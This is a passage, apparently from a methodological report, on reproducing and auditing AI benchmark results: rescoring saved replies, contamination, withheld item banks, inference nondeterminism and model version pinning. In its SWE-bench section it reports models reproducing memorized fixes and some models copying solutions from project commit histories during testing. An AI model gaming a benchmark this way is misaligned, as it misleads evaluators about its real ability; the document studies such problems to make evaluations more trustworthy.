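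Rescoring works only if the task stays the same. Xiao and Cai allow it when the reference or scorer is corrected, but they require new replies if the correction adds a missing rule to the question. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, the exact-match scorer had rejected "the entire limb" because the reference read "entire_limb". The developers changed the task for some questions by having models choose from a fixed set of answers, then ran those questions again. On one of them, the share of models answering correctly without the policy text rose from 0% to 96%. The models may have known the answer all along, or the options may have made the question easier. Rescoring the old replies with a more tolerant rule would have helped to separate these explanations.

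The same caution applies to a comparison in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026). One model scored 20.8% on a civics test when the harness searched free text for a letter, and 93.9% when it read the answer from a marked box. But the prompt included an instruction to use the box only in the second set-up, so the gap reflects changes in both extraction and prompt. Huang and colleagues now publish, next to each accuracy score, the share of replies that the harness could read.

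### The dispute over LLaMA's MMLU score

The gap between LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores is a well-known case of scoring rules changing a result. People noticed it in 2023, when the lower score appeared on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. To find the cause, Hugging Face compared three evaluation programs on the same questions and models in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*

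The original MMLU program compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the most probable letter as its answer. HELM has the model generate its answer and checks for the correct letter, so a model that outputs some other word gets no credit. The version of EleutherAI's harness behind the leaderboard compared the probabilities of whole answers, each consisting of a letter and the text of its option.

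| Model | Original program | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA 65B came first under the original program and HELM, but Falcon 40B beat it under the harness. The harness raised the score of the weakest model in the table, so no fixed correction could convert harness scores into the others. The effect of the mismatch Verma found between prompt format and scoring method also varied by model. It lowered the Qwen model's score by 56 points, Llama-3.1-8B's by 12.6 and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6.

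Scoring whole answers was probably the main cause of LLaMA's low score, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the harness also used a different prompt. It left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". HELM and the original program also differed slightly in wording, yet their scores stayed within 2.4 points of each other on all eight models tested.

Saved outputs would not have settled the dispute, because a file of whole-answer probabilities doesn't contain the probability of each letter alone under the original prompt. The harness's developers changed their MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began running all the leaderboard's models again. Readers could recompute the scores in the next large comparison, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), because it made every raw prompt and prediction public.

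### HEPToolBench's corrected scorers

HEPToolBench, Singh and Vempati's benchmark, shows how much of a correction can be made from saved replies. It tests whether models can write instructions for particle-physics software. In the native format, the model writes the software's own commands. In the structured format, it fills in named fields and ordinary code generates the commands from them. Five requests appear in both formats, and 42 deployments, each a model on a particular service, attempted all of them.

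Two native scorers in version 1.2 enforced rules that were not in the prompts. One required the output directory to have a particular name, and the other required a line reading `analysis=OFF` and a final `done`. Version 1.2.1 dropped these requirements, and Singh and Vempati rescored all 42 deployments. Passes rose from 0 to 4 on the first task but stayed at 0 on the second, so the unstated rules were not the only reason that models failed the second task.

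Version 1.2.1 still has a larger inconsistency. The structured scorers ignore explanations and formatting marks around an answer, while the native scorers reject replies that contain them. Singh and Vempati used the version 1.2 scorers to measure the effect on saved replies from 17 locally run deployments.

| Rule for extra text | Native passes | Structured passes |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected in both formats | 2 of 85 | 20 of 85 |
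| Ignored in both formats | 11 of 85 | 72 of 85 |
| Rejected in native only, as in the benchmark | 2 of 85 | 72 of 85 |

The structured format does better under every rule, which supports the benchmark's main finding. But the benchmark's rule makes it look 36 times as successful on these replies, while a consistent rule gives a ratio between 6.5 and 10. Singh and Vempati have not yet applied a consistent rule to all 42 deployments.

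The corrected scorers were not yet public as of the August 2026 paper. The paper's source files include the new item scores, so readers could recompute the version 1.2.1 totals but could not rescore the replies with the new code. Version 1.2 remains in a permanent archive, so readers can compare it with the new code once that is public.

### When a judge model did the grading

When a judge model graded the outputs, outsiders can rescore them in two ways. They can extract the verdicts again from the judge's saved replies, which needs no model calls and should reproduce the grades exactly. They can also have the judge grade the outputs again, but then a changed grade doesn't necessarily mean there is a mistake in the release. Outsiders should therefore report which method they used.

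*Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a package of its own results. For one part of the package, rerunning a procedure produced 240 observations, all identical to those in the archive. For another part, the check confirmed only that 92 stored results matched their declared values. The paper notes that even the rerun was not an external replication, because it took place on the same computer.

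*Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), a study of questions about Mexican regulations, describes a package containing nine scripts that run offline and the saved verdicts of three judge models. An outsider could use it to check how the published scores were computed from the verdicts, but not whether the judges would give the same verdicts if run again. The package was not yet public when the paper came out in October 2026, so readers can't yet check the scores this way.

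Evaluators should save each judge's verdicts separately, because a panel's combined decision can hide a bad judge. Huang and colleagues used three models to validate benchmark material and found that two of them approved between 92% and 99% of what they reviewed, so in practice the third model did nearly all the checking.

### Packages that recompute every number

Several research groups in 2026 scripted the whole recount. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), which presents a way of labelling the steps that AI agents take, has a particularly thorough script. A single command verifies the hashes of the input files, re-extracts the labels from the raw replies, and checks that they match all 990 archived rows. It also rebuilds 4,058 further records and the paper's tables, but does not repeat every development run.

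*Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends leaving raw replies out of its public release until someone has reviewed the terms for redistributing them. Without them, readers can recompute the paper's tables from the graded rows but can't rescore the replies.

*Scoring Without the Engine* (Bajemon and Rochet, 2026) tests whether a formula for scoring web pages predicts which pages AI search tools will cite. The paper comes with a command that regenerates every reported number offline, then makes 163 comparisons between the paper's headline numbers and the released files. These comparisons guard against copying errors and outdated tables, which are common when a paper goes through many drafts.

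Comparing a paper with its files doesn't protect against a mistake in the analysis itself, as Bajemon and Rochet acknowledge. In an early version of their study, the same search queries appeared in both the training data and the test data, which raised the correlation between one model's predictions and the actual citations from 0.36 to 0.57. Comparing the paper with the file would not have caught this, because the faulty analysis did produce 0.57. They found the problem with a separate test, in which a model without access to the queries did suspiciously well.

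### The runs outside the release

An exact match between the recomputed and published scores shows that the published score follows from the released files, but not that the evaluator released every run. For example, an evaluator could run the same model five times with the same settings and publish only the highest-scoring run. Each run is equally valid, but the published score will tend to be too high because it was selected for being the highest.

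The size of the bias is easy to calculate if the runs are independent and their scores vary around a common average μ in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected highest score from n runs is μ + cσ, where

c = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

with the integral taken over all values of x. Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below x. For two runs c is about 0.56, for five it is 1.16, and for ten it is 1.54. Most of the gain therefore comes from the first few extra runs, which are also the cheapest to make.

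For HEPToolBench, Singh and Vempati ran ten deployments five times each on the 28 main tasks, and the standard deviation of a deployment's pass count averaged 0.94. Publishing the best of five runs would add about 1.1 passes on average. The three leading deployments in the main results passed 20, 19 and 19 tasks, so if their scores vary by a similar amount, choosing the best run alone could change which one comes first. Singh and Vempati instead report one designated run per deployment and provide the repeated runs in a separate file.

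In the 400-item example, if σ were one percentage point, a model that averages 71.0% would have an expected best-of-five score of about 72.2%. The selected run would pass all six steps of the recount because its files are complete and its grades are correct. A recount could not reveal the other four runs, because their files would be only on the evaluator's computer.

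## Releasing, withholding and versioning the items

The checks described so far work best when the outsider has the test items. Some evaluators keep the items private because published questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models. A model that saw an item in training may answer it from memory, and its score then overstates its ability. Researchers call this contamination. One way to detect it is to write new questions in the style of an old test and compare models' scores on the two sets. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites such a comparison for GSM8K, in which some models did up to 8% better on the public questions than on the new ones.

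But if nobody outside can read the items, nobody outside can find the bad ones. A widely used programming benchmark ran into both problems.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real issue report in a public Python project. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and succeeds if its own fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after having three experts review each task. In February 2026 it announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, for two reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

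Some of the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. OpenAI had picked the tasks most likely to be faulty, so 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole set. Still, 82 tasks are 16.4% of the 500, well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated earlier.

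The other reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identifier. These results show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI didn't measure how many points this added to their scores.

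Memorization and tests that require unstated names make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original fix also knows those names. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter the task didn't mention, `edit_only`, and the model correctly stated in its reasoning that the parameter belonged to a later release of the software.

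OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. In a closer review, AI agents and a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks by then, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. This was partly because some tests were too lenient, and the models may also have memorized the original solutions.

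Outsiders could audit these tasks too. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent review of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's higher figure, because OpenAI also counted tasks as "broken" if their tests were too easy to pass.

Models can also find answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Keeping the items secret wouldn't have prevented this copying. To guard against it on SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI deletes the commit history after each issue and blocks network access.

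### What an outsider can check under each arrangement

Evaluators have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Arrangement | An outsider can check | An outsider must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | The items, the answer key and new runs | That later models did not train on the items |
| Full release with a canary string | The same, and whether a model can recite the string | That developers filter out files containing it |
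| Public sample, private remainder | The sample, and any gap between scores on the two parts | The quality of the private items |
| Identifiers and item scores, no text | Totals, exclusions and item-by-item comparisons | The questions, the key and the grading |
| Hash of a private bank | Whether a bank disclosed later is the same one | Everything else until then |
| Custodian runs the test | The stated procedure and the published scores | The items and the custodian's work |
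| Release after retirement | The items and the key, but late | Every score until the release |

A canary string is an unusual sequence of characters that the evaluator puts in every file of the item bank. Developers can search their training text for the string and remove the files that contain it. A model that can complete the string has almost certainly trained on a file that included it, but a model's failure to complete it is little evidence that it didn't. The string protects only the copies that contain it. OpenAI recommends canary strings and password protection, but the repairs behind SWE-bench Verified were also in the projects' own public repositories, which a canary in the benchmark's files would not have protected.

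SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks and keeps the rest private. The software company Tessl puts the total at 1,865, so about two fifths are public. A model that does much better on the public tasks may have trained on them, or they may be easier. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by choosing the public items at random, which also lets readers estimate the fault rate of the private items from the public ones. Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks come from private repositories, so OpenAI's 30% fault rate may not apply to the private tasks.

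Publishing a hash commits the evaluator to one set of items without revealing them, and a dated hash can later support a registration. The hash should cover the whole file, because anyone can recover a separately hashed short answer, such as "25%", by hashing every plausible number until one matches.

If the items are withheld until a benchmark retires, the models it tested may no longer be available. When Nicolaysen (2026, *norregel*) tried to test two Gemini 2.5 models in October 2026, the provider no longer offered them to new users. A late release should therefore include the saved outputs as well as the items, because rescoring those outputs may be the only check still possible. Some benchmarks avoid a single retirement date. Sharma and Chopra note that LiveCodeBench keeps adding problems so that evaluators can use ones that appeared after a model's training.

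### A withheld bank

Each item in Nicolaysen's benchmark is a question about a number in Norwegian law, such as a tax rate or an age limit, on a stated date. Software extracted the 916 items and their answers from the open data of Lovdata, a foundation that publishes Norwegian legal texts. Nicolaysen excluded 36 items with known problems and based the main results on the other 880. The scoring code classifies each reply as correct, outdated (the value from an earlier version of the rule), wrong, or uninterpretable.

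Nicolaysen published the item identifiers, the list of exclusions, the class of each answer, the scoring code and the analysis scripts. To limit contamination, Nicolaysen kept the questions, reference values and run logs private and put a canary string in the private item files. The logs are private because their metadata contains the reference values, and even with that field deleted, anyone could read the right value from a reply classed as correct.

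With the published files, readers can count the classes and confirm that Opus 5.5 answered 411 of 880 items correctly, or 46.7%. They can also restore excluded items, or see which items one model got right and another got wrong. To repeat the tests of Nicolaysen's hypotheses, they also need to know when each value took effect and which items come from the same legal provision.

The released files don't show why Haiku 4.5 answered only 0.5% of the items correctly when Sonnet 4.6 answered 40.2%. The scoring code classed 94.0% of Haiku's replies as uninterpretable. It accepts only an answer line with exactly one number, and it puts refusals in the same class as unreadable answers. Haiku may have refused to answer, or it may have answered in a form that the code rejects. The published results include examples of these replies with the numbers blacked out, but a reader who suspects the extraction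 rule would need to rescore all 880 replies.

Readers also have to trust the answer key. For the final check, Nicolaysen had language-model agents extract the values for 40 items again without seeing the key. Of these, 37 were in the main set, and none had a wrong key. If a share p of all keys were wrong, the chance of finding no error in 37 would be (1 − p)³⁷, which is 2.5% when p is 9.5%. Nicolaysen therefore reports that the check can't rule out about 80 wrong keys among the 843 items that nobody rechecked. Outsiders who had the questions could look up the law and reduce this uncertainty.

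Other teams can still replicate the study, because the legal texts are public and the paper prints one of its question templates. A team could build a similar bank of questions and see whether its models make the same kinds of mistake. Running a new model on the original items requires an arrangement with EcoDeco, a company that Nicolaysen founded. EcoDeco sells evaluations, including on these items, so the company that controls access also has a commercial interest in the benchmark, which the paper discloses.

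It is hard to prove that items have stayed secret. Nicolaysen built the benchmark with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and found on 17 October that the account was set to share data for model training. The setting was off less than three hours later, but there is no record of whether training had already used sessions that contained the items. Such training could affect the scores of later Claude models, but not those of the models that Nicolaysen ran through commercial services, because their stated training data ended before the items existed.

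### A public bank

Sharma and Chopra, by contrast, published the problem descriptions, the code and all six test cases for each problem in EsoLang-Bench. The benchmark has 80 programming problems, which models must solve in five deliberately awkward languages, including Brainfuck, whose programs use only eight different symbols. A solution counts only if it produces exactly the expected output in every test case, so one wrong test case would make a problem unsolvable. Any reader can check the test cases for such errors.

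The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, which is good evidence that the descriptions and test cases are sound. The highest score in the unusual languages was 11.2%, or nine problems. Anyone can repeat both tests with a new model, without the original evaluators' permission.

The protection against contamination comes from the choice of languages. When Sharma and Chopra counted, GitHub had 684,596 repositories tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare, another programming language. They also argue that developers have no commercial reason to train on these rare languages. Both points help explain why the tested models had little to memorize, but they are less reassuring now that the problems are public. A developer seeking a better score could generate Brainfuck programs and use the published cases to keep the ones that work. If a later model does well, outsiders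 won't be able to tell from the score whether it learned the language or just those 80 problems.

### NIST's blind tests

A custodian can run a test without giving the items to the public or to the model's developer. NIST (2026) described this role for itself in the July road map for its AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE). Data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, model providers submit models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. The *AITE Overview* lists three tests, with 641 trials on quantum devices, 10,000 on human genome data and 3,000 on public-safety video.

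NIST publishes a description of each test. In the genome test, as NIST (2026) specifies it, the model sees an image of DNA sequencing data and a list of genetic variants, and must decide whether the whole list is correct. The score is

C = (P_miss + P_false alarm) / 2,

where P_miss is the share of faulty lists that the model accepts and P_false alarm is the share of correct lists that it rejects. Lower is better. A model that ignored the images and accepted every list would score (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

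The one example model in NIST's *AITE Test Results* scored 0.5606, with a 95% interval from 0.5492 to 0.5721, so it did worse than a model that ignores the images. The model may have consistently misread the images, the scoring code may have parsed its replies incorrectly, or the labels may be wrong. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right, because the specification doesn't define how to count an unreadable reply and the results page has no item scores.

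The arrangement still has clear advantages over an item bank that its author keeps. NIST isn't selling the models it tests, and it scores every model on the same items with the same metric. NIST could also make the results easier to check without exposing the data, by publishing each model's score on each item under a neutral identifier. Its TREC archive gives outsiders much more material.

### Finding a faulty item from the scores

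Item scores can point to a bad question even when its text is private. In this constructed example, 1 means right and 0 means wrong.

| Model | Score on the rest of the bank | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 80% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 70% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 30% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Items 2 and 3 look equally hard because two of the five models got each one right, but the strongest models solved item 2 and the weakest solved item 3. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* recommends also examining discrimination, which is how well an item separates stronger models from weaker ones. A simple measure is the average score of the models that got the item right minus the average score of those that got it wrong. This gives 72.5 − 30 = 42.5 points for item 1, 85 − 50 = 35 for item 2, and 40 − 80 = −40 for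 item 3.

A negative value often means the answer key is wrong, so that better models lose credit for the right answer. It can also arise by chance. If two of five models got an item right purely by luck, they would be the two weakest one time in ten. An evaluator should use the measure, computed on as many models as possible, to choose which items to read, and should look at the question and the replies before changing anything.

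The measure misses a faulty item that every model fails, because there are no successes to compare. OpenAI found its flawed tasks by looking at repeated failures instead. Contamination can also hide a faulty item, because the item will appear to discriminate well once the strongest models have memorised the answer that its faulty test requires.

### Versions of a bank

Corrections to the items can change a score, so each score should be reported with the version of the item bank used. Epoch AI keeps a public log of changes to the harness and tasks in its version of SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it changed the harness, the computing environments and the token limits, raised the version number to 2.0.0 and retested key models. Scores rose significantly, and its default graph now leaves out the older scores. For three later changes that it didn't expect to affect scores, it raised only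 the last digit of the version number.

Nicolaysen reopened the bank three times before testing any model, because checks kept finding errors in the dates, and then locked it for good. Errors found since then go into a list of errata, and the analysis excludes the affected items where necessary. This kept the items the same across two runs in October, but the exclusions still mattered. One hypothesis was that models give outdated values more often for rules that changed after their training data ended. The difference was 17.8 percentage points in the main analysis and 10.6 with all 916 items. Only 115 usable answers concerned rules that had changed so recently, so a few dozen items could move the estimate a long way. (Nicolaysen doesn't consider the effect robust in any case, because a stricter definition of "outdated" reduced it to 3.9 points.)

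To compare scores from an old and a new version, an evaluator should use the items that both versions contain. For example, if version 1 has 100 items and version 2 drops 10 faulty ones and adds 20 hard ones, the evaluator should compare scores on the 90 shared items.

| | Model A, tested on version 1 | Model B, tested on version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The 90 shared items | 69 right | 72 right |
| The 10 dropped items | 1 right | Not tested |
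| The 20 new items | Not tested | 4 right |
| Published score | 70 of 100, 70.0% | 76 of 110, 69.1% |
| Score on the shared items | 76.7% | 80.0% |

Model A has a slightly higher published score, but model B did better on the questions that both models answered. An item no longer belongs in that shared set if its question changed between versions.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) asks leaderboards to publish a second score on any cleaner subset, along with the results of audits and leak checks. Readers could then see how much a ranking depends on the questionable items. Small exclusions may make very little difference. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out 16 of the 500 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points, but GPT-5 Mini's score moves only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

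When the item bank is public, the newer model is more likely than the older one to have seen the shared subset in training, because that subset contains the oldest items. Model B's 3.3-point lead might come from that exposure, and the 20 new items can't show whether it does until someone runs model A on them too.

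## Running the models again

A rerun requires the same model as well as the same items. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider decides which version replies and how long it stays available. An open-weight model is easier to rerun, because its developer publishes the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. It can still give different replies to the same prompt.

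### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same reply

A model can reply differently to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always picks the token with the highest score. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to rounding.

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 does the same. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits but has the same problem. When the lab repeatedly shuffled eight numbers whose true sum is zero, it got 102 different totals.

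A model's score for each possible next token depends on many sums like this. The server divides the work among the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) in a way that depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests it is handling together. Each core can do whole sums when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and add up the parts afterwards. Batch size varies with traffic, so other people's requests can change the rounding in one's own.

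These differences are tiny and usually harmless, but when two tokens have almost the same score, they can change which one scores higher. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so one different token can change the rest of the reply.

A common explanation for why replies vary is that parallel cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. The lab rejects this, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result. In principle, then, someone who runs one prompt at a time, on one machine with unchanged software, should get the same reply every time.

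To measure the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, so a grader would probably have accepted either. Different wording doesn't always change the score, but a small change is more likely to affect the answer when it occurs in a long chain of reasoning.

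The lab then rewrote the operations that involve long sums so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, a property called batch invariance. For example, ordinary software might divide a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250, or into a different number of parts if the server is busier. The new version always divides it into three parts of 256 and one of 232. After this change, all 1,000 replies were identical.

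The batch-invariant software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after some improvement. Running requests one at a time would also avoid the problem, but Gond, Kamath and colleagues warn in *LLM-42* that turning off batching severely reduces the number of requests a server can handle. They propose a different method, partly because batch-invariant software slows down every request, including those that don't need identical output.

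Evaluators no longer have to write this software themselves. vLLM, a widely used program that runs open models, has a batch-invariance feature that users turn on by setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`, according to the manual page *Batch Invariance*. As of November 2026 the feature was still in beta. It works on many Nvidia, AMD and Intel processors, and the developers have tested it on models including several from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and DeepSeek families. It also works at temperatures above zero if the user fixes the random seed. SGLang, a similar program, has a deterministic mode that builds on the lab's work, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

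Batch invariance doesn't ensure that an outsider will reproduce the original evaluator's replies, because a different GPU or software version can still change the arithmetic. Identical replies can also make results look more precise than they are. If ten items depend on near-ties, a deterministic rerun will settle each one the same way every time, and the evaluator won't learn that they could have gone the other way.

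### Which copy of the model ran

A simpler problem with many reruns of open models is that nobody recorded exactly which files the evaluator used. Developers can update a model on Hugging Face after its release, so loading it by name fetches the latest files unless the user pins a revision, meaning they also specify the identifier of one saved state.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, tested seven open models on four benchmarks. Their configuration files set `revision: null` for every model and dataset, although pinning each model to a version would have taken only one line. When they later looked for evidence of which versions they had used, they found identifiers for only three of the seven models. For one of those, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, they found three saved states, so its version is still somewhat uncertain. Anyone can download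 the other four models today but can't tell whether the files have changed since the study. The unpinned datasets matter less because Manik and Wang saved the identifiers of the items they selected.

The study also used two software environments. In the prepared file for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the correct option was A for all 500 selected questions. Manik and Wang shuffled the options and reran the benchmark on the same server, but by then a central library, `transformers`, had gone from version 4.57.6 to 5.12.1. Their final rankings combine results from both environments. Always answering A scores 100% on the original file and 23.8% on the shuffled one, so rerunning the original file would have repeated the flaw.

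Quantisation can also cause a mismatch. It stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, which can change the model's scores, as in Verma's comparisons of compressed models. Manik and Wang checked for it by loading all seven models again and found none that used 4-bit or 8-bit weights. Evaluators can avoid this check by recording the precision when they run a model.

Chat templates are easier to overlook. A template adds the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply, and it normally comes with the model's files. If the developer changes it, the model receives a different prompt even though the weights are the same. Pinning the revision usually keeps the template the same too, and comparing the full prompt with a saved copy shows whether the template changed.

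Using the same set-up for every model can also suit some models badly. Phi-4-Reasoning scored between 0.8% and 4.2% on GSM8K in Manik and Wang's main comparison, but the scoring code found no answer in more than 95% of its replies. Nearly all of them contained a long reasoning trace, and the limit was 512 tokens. Manik and Wang attribute the low scores to a mismatch between the model and their pipeline. The limit may have cut off many replies before the answer, which a rerun with a higher limit could test.

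### What can change in a hosted model

With a hosted model, the evaluator can't inspect the files and has to rely on a name. An alias such as "gpt-4o" may point to different versions over time. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) report in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that GPT-4o had three dated versions at the time of writing, and that the default could change with each release. They also cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions.

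Requesting a dated snapshot avoids that problem, but leaves others. OpenAI promises that a "pinned model is stable", but Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has shown how well this holds in practice. Anthropic says in its documentation that the weights behind a model identifier stay fixed, but that changes to the systems serving the model may have minor effects on the model's behaviour. Providers also retire snapshots. Both GPT-3.5 versions in the prime-number test are gone, so nobody can run that comparison again.

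The provider may also add text or tools that the evaluator can't see. Most chat products put hidden instructions from the provider, called a system prompt, before the user's message. They may filter replies, search the web or draw on the user's earlier conversations. Evaluators can avoid some of this by using the provider's programming interface (API) instead of the chat product, but they still can't see everything that happens to a request.

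Settings may not work as documented. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested several providers before a study and found one that rejected temperature zero and accepted only 0.6. On another service, a reasoning mode exceeded the documented limit on reply length 39-fold. They recommend testing each setting and saving the model name returned with each reply, since it may show which snapshot an alias pointed to.

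Missing or broken materials can be a bigger obstacle than changes in the model. Angermeir and colleagues selected 18 software-engineering studies that used OpenAI's models and appeared to have complete files, but 13 turned out to be too incomplete to run. They could not fully reproduce any of the other five, although two seemed to reproduce in part.

### The shared-endpoint study

Zhu and Zhang's September 2026 study shows how much a hosted model can vary when the evaluator does everything else right. Zhu and Zhang wanted to know whether one model could tell, from part of another model's working, whether the final answer would be correct. Before testing this, they required the observing model to give consistent readings, with thresholds set in advance. The model failed this requirement in both preregistered campaigns, so they never tested their original question.

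The models ran on shared endpoints, which process many customers' requests on the same machines. In the first campaign, the observer read parts of four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems and gave each solution a probability of being correct. Zhu and Zhang repeated a tenth of these measurements and compared the observer's rankings of the four solutions using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They required a median of at least 0.90 and got 0.400.

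The probabilities had barely moved, with a median change of 0.007. The order changed because many solutions were practically tied. In a typical group, the two closest probabilities differed by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, far less than the change between repeats. For about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all correct or all wrong, so there was little to rank. More sampling wouldn't have solved this. Zhu and Zhang simulated designs with up to 748,000 calls, and none met the threshold in any of 500 attempts.

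In the second campaign, a judge model ranked ten solutions at a time. Zhu and Zhang resent 100 byte-identical requests at least 24 hours later. They required 99 of the rankings to match exactly, but only 78 did.

Every call in both campaigns got a valid response without a retry, and in the second the hashes confirmed that all 100 requests were unchanged. The model name and other details in the responses were also the same. These checks show that the right request arrived and a well-formed reply came back, but they can't detect variation in the server's calculations. A full ranking is very sensitive to that variation, because swapping two neighbouring solutions makes it count as different.

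Less demanding measures would have made the same 100 replays look much better. The top-ranked solution was the same in 95 of them, and 98.6% of all pairs of solutions kept their order. Zhu and Zhang had ruled out switching to either measure after seeing the results. (They disclose that they fixed part of the second campaign's calibration after two early results, but the 99% threshold came before the replay.)

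They first suspected that the provider had changed something overnight. To check, they sent the 100 requests five times a day on two days. The median agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days, so the wait made no noticeable difference. A second round over five days gave 81.5% and 81.0%. They also tried four providers and looked at the system fingerprint, a field supposed to identify the provider's current set-up.

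| Provider | Median same-day agreement | System fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 87.9% | The same throughout |
| OpenAI | 85.0% | 19 different values in one day's runs |
| Qwen | 77.5% | Missing |
| Mistral | 74.0% | Missing |

The fingerprint didn't help predict which rankings would match. OpenAI's replies agreed slightly less often when the fingerprint was the same (85.4%) than when it differed (88.4%), and some of DeepSeek's replies changed even though its fingerprint was constant.

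Zhu and Zhang also ran an open model on their own server with vLLM's batch-invariant mode. When they sent one request at a time, the rankings matched in 98.7% of comparisons, excluding malformed replies. With eight other streams of requests running, agreement fell to 89.3%. Heavy traffic can cause as much variation as they saw on the shared endpoints, although this doesn't prove it did so there.

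The result also conflicts with Thinking Machines Lab's 1,000 identical replies, and the hardware may be part of the reason. An earlier version of the vLLM manual limited batch invariance to Nvidia GPUs with a "compute capability" of 9.0 or higher. Zhu and Zhang used an RTX 4090-class GPU, and the RTX 4090 has a compute capability of 8.9. If the limit applied to their version of vLLM, they were using the feature on unsupported hardware. Either way, evaluators should test for identical output under realistic traffic rather than assume the setting guarantees it.

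These agreement rates don't mean that a fifth of ordinary benchmark grades would change in a rerun, because ranking ten similar solutions is unusually sensitive and most right-or-wrong items aren't near-ties. The study applies more directly to benchmarks that use a judge model to rank replies, where combining several rankings could help. In Zhu and Zhang's simulations, two combined rankings matched 98% of the time when each was built from five rankings, and 99.9% when each was built from nine.

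Zhu and Zhang say their main mistake was setting thresholds without knowing how much the readings normally varied. They estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the study's calls would have shown that neither threshold was achievable. Someone planning a rerun can measure this variation by sending a sample of items to the model several times before paying for the full benchmark.

### Whether closed models can support scientific claims

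Michaelov and colleagues argued in March 2026 that closed models, as providers currently offer them, are unsuitable for most research on how language models behave. Such research usually aims to say something about future behaviour, which requires a model's name to keep referring to the same system, and outsiders can't verify that it does. A difference between two closed models' scores may also come from a hidden prompt, a filter or a tool instead of the language models themselves.

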